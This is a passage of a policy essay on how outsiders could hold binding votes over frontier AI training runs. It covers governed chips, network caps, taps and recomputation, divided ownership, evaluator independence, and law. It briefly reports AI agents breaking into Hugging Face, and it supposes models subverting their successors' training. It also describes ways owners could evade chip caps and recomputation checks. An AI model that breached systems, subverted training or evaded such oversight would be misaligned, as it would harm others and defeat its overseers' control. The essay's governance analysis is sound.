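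The technology for these ceremonies is mature, and the consortium could copy the procedures almost unchanged. But the ceremonies protect the key only until its release. After that, the developer can read the model from a server, even if three honest representatives watched a flawless ceremony.

### Chips in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would extend the protection of a signing device to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a sealed enclosure that contains the AI chip, all its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt, record or block it.

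The enclosure would defend against attacks like TEE.fail, because the wires between the chip and its memory would be inside it. If someone tried to cut it open, sensors would trigger a circuit that erased the secrets of both chips, including the key for signing attestations. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. It would work independently of the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely and disable a country's chips from abroad.

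The members' vote would then act on the hardware directly. A guarantee processor could stay out of a large training run until it received enough signatures, under update rules like those discussed earlier. This would help in the first days of a run, when the members have no valuable checkpoint to withhold. It would also apply to machines outside the enrolled cluster if they contained governed chips.

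But no such chip is on sale. Ansari rates flexHEG as requiring research and development, and cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The effect on performance is also unknown, because nobody has published a study of a guarantee processor handling all of a chip's traffic. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security.

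Simpler designs exist on paper. One that Ansari describes would scatter thousands of tiny blocks across the AI chip, each stopping part of the chip when its license runs out. Even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but they would have no enclosure, so an attacker could reach them more easily. Another option is to adapt the counters that existing chips use to track their activity. This would be cheapest, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can access those counters, which engineers designed for debugging.

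Whoever designs the guarantee processor could hide a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, and they expect rival states to have similar doubts about any chip designed by one side. They suggest making the design open and justifying each choice. If the sides still couldn't agree, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different outputs. Each side could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think the added cost might be tolerable, for example if the overhead rose from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price.

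A sound design also needs honest manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors watch the factories, send guarantee processors to randomly chosen testing sites, and take detailed images of a sample to compare with the design. Each customer would receive a random mix of devices, so that a buyer who had corrupted one batch couldn't count on receiving devices from it.

The main objection is that ordinary chips would remain in use for years. A developer with a large stock of them could train outside the scheme, so governments would have to register those chips or phase them out. A consortium of auditors and partner firms couldn't do that alone.

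### Limits on how many chips can work together

O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions of a less ambitious approach, which would limit the connections between chips and leave each chip otherwise unrestricted. A single chip would take too long to train a frontier model, so a developer that can't connect many chips can't easily train such a model in secret.

In the "fixed set" version, the manufacturer assembles a group of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. In the "adjustable cap" version, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. It accepts no more partners than its cap allows, and only an authorized party can raise the cap. The consortium could be that party. It might let the developer connect 1,000 chips for experiments without a vote but require one to connect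 100,000.

The cap suits an outside vote better than a fixed set of chips because the members can change it for each run. Broken chips are also easier to replace under a cap. O'Gara and colleagues list replacing them in a fixed set as an unsolved problem.

The limits would be hard to maintain against an owner. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as bridges between supposedly separate groups. Each group would calculate on its own data, and the bridges would carry only the averaged gradients. The owner would then need to break only those few devices instead of every chip. The owner could also try to send data through the ordinary processors, but this would be slower.

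Training methods that need little communication are another problem. Ansari mentions a proposal to limit traffic outside a group to less than one gigabyte per second. If a group has a single connection at that speed and the model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, sending a full set of updates would take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Doing this after every ten-second step would make training about 200 times slower. But if the groups exchanged updates only every 500 steps, they would calculate for 83 minutes between exchanges and could send one set of updates while calculating the next. The limit would then barely slow training, as long as the model still learned well from such infrequent exchanges.

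Ansari reports that startups have already used low-communication methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. This suggests that the limits will become less valuable, but it doesn't prove that they would fail, because frontier models are much larger. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative. Limits on cluster size that rely on external network equipment could come sooner, but the owner can reach that equipment more easily.

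### Watching the cables and repeating the work

So far the members have had to trust a chip that someone else made. Network taps and recomputation could avoid this. A tap on an optical fiber diverts a little of the light to a recorder, which the members can build and own, and lets the rest through. The recorder keeps only hashes of the traffic. The developer keeps the full data, so its secrets can stay on site.

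The members would then pick moments at random and ask the developer for the data from those moments. If the data don't match the recorder's hashes, the developer has falsified its records. If they match, someone repeats the declared calculation on separate machines and checks that it produces the same traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* examines this kind of evidence for traffic entering and leaving a data center.

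Recording everything inside the cluster would be much harder. With 100,000 GPUs each sending 400 gigabits per second, the network would carry five petabytes every second, more than anyone could store for long. The members could tap the connections to the outside world and a sample of the internal ones.

Repeating a sample of training steps is more manageable. In the earlier example, the run has 864,000 steps of ten seconds each. A separate cluster of 1,000 GPUs, 1 percent of the size, would need about 17 minutes per step, so it could repeat 1 percent of the steps during the run for about $10 million. The members would have a 95 percent chance of repeating at least one altered step if the developer had altered 300, but just under a 10 percent chance if it had altered ten.

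The developer has to commit to its records before it learns which steps the members will choose. It also has to save the model's state just before each of those steps, or the members must replay everything since the last checkpoint. Because of rounding, different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the members have to allow small discrepancies. A clever developer might hide a change within those discrepancies.

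Whoever runs the second cluster handles the model. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit to use a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The training cluster then doesn't need a mutually trusted chip, but both sides must trust a much smaller site elsewhere. Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for training on this scale and left provably secure and efficient protocols to future work. Ansari accordingly rates proofs of training as requiring research and development.

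Taps and recomputation mainly detect violations, and a tap can't stop a forbidden run. The members could, however, slow down theft by keeping the cluster's connection to the outside world narrow. A two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours to leave through a one-gigabit connection, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. This helps against a remote thief but does little against an owner, who can carry a hard drive out the door, so the members would still need inspectors at the exits.

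### Several owners for one cluster

The most direct way to weaken a single owner's control is to have several owners. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has outlined a project in which countries would develop advanced AI together. The countries would hold shares of the votes, and the project would encrypt the model's weights and split the key among them. They would also share kill switches for the data centers. In one variant, each country would own some of the GPUs.

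The keys and switches matter because votes alone may not bind the largest member. A country with more than half the votes would win every decision made by simple majority. But if it held only one share of a key that required several, it still couldn't decrypt the weights by itself. A kill switch has a similar effect, which also depends on how many countries must agree to use it. If any one country could use it, each would have a veto over training, but if several had to agree, one country couldn't stop a run by itself.

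Owning some of the GPUs may give a country less power than it appears to, depending on how the cluster divides the work. Suppose five owners each have 20 percent of the machines, and each owner's machines train a complete copy of the model on different data. If one owner pulls out halfway through a 100-day run, the other four can finish in 62.5 more days instead of 50, a delay of less than two weeks. Each owner also has the whole model on machines in its possession, so five parties could extract it instead of one.

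The owners could instead divide the model. A neural network consists of layers, and each owner's machines could hold a fifth of them. Training data would pass through all five groups of machines at every step, so any owner could halt the run by switching off its machines. An owner that broke into its own servers would find only a fifth of the model. To maintain this limit, the project would have to prevent the software from moving layers between owners after a failure. Each owner would also need its own spare machines, and a fault in any group would delay the others.

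The technical parts of this arrangement are fairly ordinary, since developers already divide models among many machines, but the politics are much harder. Governments would have to found the project, pay for it and accept that others could stop it. A frontier developer with its own data center would have to sell most of the machines, and it has little reason to do so unless a government requires it or offers something in return, such as money, land or power.

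Outsiders could get a smaller hold by owning one part that the cluster needs, such as the network switches. The developer could replace the switches, but buying new ones would take time and many people would notice. A government that wanted a physical hold quickly would probably do better to start with a separate host and resident inspectors, and develop governed chips in the meantime.

| Hold | What it prevents | What it only detects | Who must cooperate |
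|---|---|---|---|
| Separate host with a key | Key release to machines outside its building, and tampering by the developer's staff alone | Power use or traffic that doesn't fit the declared run | The host, and any other host the developer could move to |
| Resident inspectors and seals | Very little, beyond tampering in front of an inspector | Opened servers, added devices and missing machines | The site's owner, which must admit inspectors at all hours |
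| Signing devices with outsiders' keys | Use of those devices without enough representatives, if they keep their cards | Drilled safes and broken seals | The site's owner and the representatives |
| Governed chips | Memory attacks, and unapproved large runs on those chips | Compromised batches found by sampling | Chip makers, buyers and probably several governments |
| Limits on networking chips | Conventional large runs without approval | Attempts to connect unauthorized chips | Makers of chips and network equipment, and whoever sets the cap |
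| Taps and recomputation | Nothing directly, though a narrow connection slows remote theft | Altered training, false records and undeclared work | The developer, and a neutral party to repeat the work |
| Divided ownership | Training or copying the whole model alone, if each owner holds different layers | An owner's faulty results, if others repeat its work | All the owners, and usually their governments |

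## Who would vote, and how independent they would be

On March 23, 2022, thieves stole about $600 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin bridge, a service that moved cryptocurrency in and out of the online game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine keys, and Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. A fifth key belonged to Axie DAO, an organization of the game's users. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, Axie DAO had allowed it to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Once the thieves were inside Sky Mavis's systems, they could produce all five signatures. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

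Sky Mavis raised the number of keys needed to approve a withdrawal from five to eight, so thieves with the same five would have needed three more. But two missing signatures were then enough to block a withdrawal, so Sky Mavis could veto one with its own four keys. It also recruited other organizations to hold keys, which addressed the underlying fault that one company controlled too many of them.

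The case suggests a test of independence: count the separate controllers, not the votes. A controller is whoever can decide how a vote goes, whether by holding the key, giving orders to the holder or borrowing the right to sign. The number that matters is the fewest controllers who can pass a change together. For Ronin it looked like five and was one. (Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed a similar count for cryptocurrencies in 2017 and called it the Nakamoto coefficient, after Bitcoin's inventor.)

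The consortium from the opening example needs three of its five votes to approve code. Two government agencies, an auditing firm, a university laboratory and a partner company have one vote each. If one minister can dismiss the heads of both agencies, that minister controls two votes. Suppose also that the developer is the auditing firm's largest client, gives the laboratory free computing time and has sold the partner a stake. The five votes then have only two controllers, and the developer, which has no vote itself, has enough leverage over the other three members to get its own code approved.

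Influence is weaker than control. Sky Mavis could sign for Axie DAO, whereas a client can only punish an auditor after the vote, and some auditors will vote no anyway. A workable rule would count two parties as one if either can use the other's key, replace the other's voter, or cut off most of the other's income or access at will. The consortium would have to repeat the count regularly, because members merge, change funders and lend each other access. It should also count how many separate targets a thief would have to breach, since three honest members who keep their keys with the same cloud provider are only one target.

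### Governments

A government is the only member that can search a data center, prosecute a company for lying to it, or forbid a run outright. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what companies could tell their home governments before a run starts, including the run's dates and expected compute, a description of the data, and the cluster's location and owner.

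Belfield points out that a government can check these items against each other. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer declares a run of 10²⁶ operations, that run accounts for only 29 of the 100 days, and the government can demand to know what the cluster does on the other 71. An auditor could do the same calculation but couldn't force the developer to answer.

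The same authority makes a government's veto easy to abuse. A minister could hold up a run until the developer agreed to build something for the police or to put its next data center in a particular district. An election in the middle of a run could also change who casts the government's vote. And governments may lack people who can judge training code. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly because relying on governments alone would mean relying on their technical expertise, capacity and agility. Several contributors to that paper work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the earlier estimate of ten full-time reviewers per member supports it, since few agencies could hire ten such people at public salaries.

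### Auditors

Auditors have the expertise, but their weakness is that they depend on the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from the industry, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that reduce this dependence.

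METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed frontier developers most often, shows how independent an evaluator can get. METR says donations fund its work, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them. It also works with several developers at once, so it could lose one and still have others to evaluate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models.

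Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would often have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion."

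METR's published work is evidence against the first charge. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion and had counted a missing survey answer as a no. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and not to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but didn't. However, an unfavorable review causes a developer some embarrassment, while a vote to halt costs $10 million a day in the example, so we can't tell from METR's record how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that stopped a run. Gyges' second charge holds on that point, because Anthropic lets its evaluators in voluntarily.

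In the May review, METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence. As a reviewer, METR could publish both opinions, but if it had been voting, it would have had to decide which one should determine its vote.

Other arrangements do worse on the test. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for Accenture's evaluation work, although Anthropic's stated view is that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its new outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, which counts in its favor, but an assessor that its client might later buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that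 client.

An auditor with a vote would also be a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its servers in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

### Partners, rivals and foreign states

Cloud hosts and investors understand clusters, but they profit from the developer's success, so they will tend to approve too much. Their votes are more useful for technical decisions, such as admitting spare machines, than for a decision to halt.

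A rival developer has the opposite bias. It could read the training code better than anyone and doesn't depend on the developer's money, but it gains from every day of delay. Belfield notes that competition law may also make it hard for rivals to share commercially sensitive information directly, and suggests passing it through a third party or a government process. Two developers that sat on each other's consortiums might also trade votes, each approving the other's changes. They would still count as two controllers under the test, even though they were acting as one.

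Foreign states are the only members sure to be separate from the home government. They may also be the hardest to admit, because export rules and secrecy laws can forbid a developer from showing them its technology. A foreign member could still vote based on what an attestation reveals, or vote only on halts, which require it to know less. Giving foreign states more than this would probably take a treaty, as in the international project that Forethought outlined.

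| Candidate | What it adds | Who else might control its vote | Its likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | Legal force | Whoever can dismiss its officials | Refusing for unrelated reasons, or approving what it hasn't understood |
| Auditor | Expertise | The developer, through fees or access | Approving to keep its place |
| University laboratory | Expertise without a product to sell | Its funders, which may include the developer | Deciding slowly |
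| Cloud host or investor | Knowledge of the machines | The developer, as customer or holding | Approving too much |
| Rival developer | The best understanding of the code | Nobody, unless rivals trade votes | Refusing too much |
| Foreign state | Independence from the home government | An ally with influence over it | Refusing to slow a competitor |

No candidate is independent of everyone, so a consortium would do better to choose members whose dependencies differ. An auditor that fears losing access, a government that wants leverage and a foreign state that fears falling behind are all biased, but the developer can't win all three votes with the same favor.

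### What outsiders could see, publish and stop in late 2026

METR's place at Anthropic is the nearest thing to a seat inside a frontier developer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company computers and desks, and 春夏冬 reports that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture.

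Anthropic withholds the architecture by default because it believes that leaking it would be especially harmful and that evaluators seldom need the architecture to assess risk. Evaluators can request it, and Anthropic can approve the request internally. But training code describes the architecture in detail, so a voting member who approves that code by reading it would routinely need information that METR gets only by exception.

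METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic decides which information falls into those categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified and how much access it had.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is broader than the fixed categories it announced in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR about most of the evidence.

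A second document from the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A member with a vote could have asked for a pause while people settled the question. METR instead published an opinion on November 5, 113 days after July 15, by which time the 100-day run in the example would have ended.

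OpenAI followed on November 16. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organizations, each with its own scope:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
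- METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is frank about the limits: OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It accepts no payment.
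- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics said the agreements fell short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

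| Evaluator | Power to see | Power to publish | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal tools and information, but normally not the architecture | Without approval, subject to redactions in agreed categories | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records, and approved employees | Two reports, subject to redactions | None |
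| METR at OpenAI | Samples from one large training run | Its findings, subject to redactions | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, on released models only, subject to redactions | None, but it can take concerns to a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some findings as the work progresses | None |

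Neither company has announced that these evaluators can stop a run, refuse a machine or reject code. Transluce comes closest, because its complete findings go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a model's release. But the committee's members are directors of the foundation that oversees the company, so outsiders can give them evidence but don't make the decision.

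### What would make a vote legally binding

Keys can enforce a vote only while the developer keeps its machines in the scheme, so the members also need some legal power over the developer. A contract would be the quickest way to arrange this. It would say which clusters and changes the vote covers, who replaces a member that leaves, and how much notice the developer must give before it can dismiss a member.

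Contracts do little to stop a developer that is willing to break them. Courts normally award money to cover a loss, and an auditor loses almost nothing when a developer trains without permission. The members could agree in advance on a large sum the developer would owe for a breach, but US courts treat a sum far above any plausible loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. A judge could order the developer to stop, but perhaps only after days or weeks, and a 100-day run that is 90 percent complete needs only ten more days to finish.

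Corporate law offers another route. Since 2024, Delaware has expressly allowed a company to promise a shareholder that it will get someone's consent before taking certain actions. A member could hold a few shares for this purpose, but Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who hold equity in the company they examine, so the shares would have to be worth too little to matter.

A government could instead make the vote a condition of a license the developer already needs, such as an export license for chips in a foreign data center. It could also write the condition into its purchase contracts, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. If the developer broke the condition, the government could withdraw the license or the contract without proving any loss. The condition would bind only developers that need the license or want the government's business, and a new administration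 could drop it as easily as the old one imposed it.

Only a statute could cover every developer, even those that would never volunteer. It could also protect members from lawsuits over honest votes and set deadlines for them. In the United States, it would raise a constitutional problem if the voters were private. The Supreme Court held in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) that Congress can't give private parties the power to regulate others in their industry. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court accepted a private company's role in a telephone subsidy program because the company remained subordinate to a federal agency. Congress would therefore probably have to let an agency overrule private auditors. Under the independence test, the agency would then control their votes as well as its own, so the law could leave a consortium of five with only one controller.

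A statute would also need a standard for refusing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured safety claims that others could cleanly verify. A developer that appealed a refusal would ask the court which rule its code had broken. Until researchers have better methods, members could defend a refusal more easily if it rested on a narrow ground, such as that new code can export the model or switches off a monitor, than if it rested on a general judgment that a run is too dangerous.

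### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would give the federal government some of these powers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None was law as of December 4, 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. (The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.)

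| | What the outsiders act on | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The release of an advanced model | After most of the training | The regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The company's work, which evaluators watch from inside | During development | The regulator |
| A vote over a cluster | Machines and code | Before each change to a run | Several members |

Approval before release comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst can arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo says tests of finished models could not have caught the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, because the problem arose much earlier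 in development. A developer could also keep its most dangerous model unreleased and still comply fully with a release rule.

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closer to a vote because its evaluators would be present during development. They could warn the regulator that a company was about to change its training, and the regulator might then use its power to block the model. But an order blocking the model would rely on the threat of punishment, whereas a vote tied to keys stops unapproved servers by default because they lack the key. The two would work well together, since the draft's evaluators could cast the government's vote in a consortium and the law could punish a developer that moved its training elsewhere.

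Unlike a consortium, the bills would bind competitors equally. But they would put a single controller in charge, so if an administration didn't want to slow a favored company, no other member could refuse in its place. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028.

Voluntary arrangements may fill some of that time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to finish a proposal for government support of such evaluators by December 15. The proposal would cover who would fund them, what they could see and how they would stay independent.

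### Why a developer might accept

If a developer accepted a binding vote, a customer or government body, such as a bank or a defense ministry, could check that outsiders had approved the software that trained a model, rather than rely on the developer's promise. Insurers might charge the developer less, and a government might be slower to impose its own rules.

The vote would also protect the developer from its own people. One engineer with enough access can hide a change in the training code or copy the model, and an executive can order others to do it. If three outsiders have to approve the code, a bribed engineer could not change it alone. The insider could also be an AI, since models now write much of the code that trains their successors. Apollo is looking for models that subvert their successors' training at OpenAI.

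However, a developer can get most of this protection without outsiders by dividing the keys among five of its own departments and requiring three of them to sign. Like the two-person rule, this stops a bribed engineer but not someone who can give orders to everyone involved. Outsiders therefore add protection against the company's own leaders, who have to agree to the arrangement.

Invented figures can illustrate how this compares with the cost of delay. Suppose routine votes delay a 100-day run by a total of 3.5 days, at a cost of $35 million. Suppose also that an insider attack would cost $1 billion and that the vote halves the chance of one. If that chance is 2 percent per run without the vote, the vote saves $10 million on average, which leaves the developer $25 million worse off. The chance would have to be 7 percent for the security benefit alone to cover the cost of the delay. Below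 that, customers, insurers or governments would have to make up the difference, and one large government contract could easily do so.

Delay also weakens a developer's market position. If rivals release a model every few months, a developer that alone has to wait for votes may permanently lose customers, and no estimate of the cost of idle machines includes that loss. Developers would find it much easier to accept a vote that applied to all of them at once.

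Secrecy may be the harder objection to overcome. Each member that reads training code could leak it or have it stolen. Anthropic's refusal to routinely share its architecture even with a trusted evaluator suggests that a developer would resist showing its code to five members. Having a trusted execution environment (TEE) inspect the code would expose less of it, but the members would also learn less about what they were approving.

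Voting also creates legal risk for both the developer and the members. A signed refusal in the ledger, or a warning attached to a yes vote, would be strong evidence for anyone who later sues the developer, so the company's lawyers may prefer that nobody records them. A victim of a harmful update might also sue the auditor that approved it, so members would want insurance or a promise from the developer to cover their costs. That promise would give the developer another way to influence their votes.

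The law could turn this objection into a reason to accept outside votes. If developers were liable for their models' unintended actions, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes, Congress could reduce the damages for models whose training had passed an outside vote. Developers would then want the votes, but they would look for members known to vote yes. Such a rule should therefore let someone other than the developer choose the members.

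A developer could try the idea first with outside evaluators who are already on site. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have company computers and most of the information they would need, so giving them a key that could halt a run for 24 hours would be technically simple. But Anthropic could remove the evaluators the day after they used it, unless it had already agreed to a notice period longer than the run.
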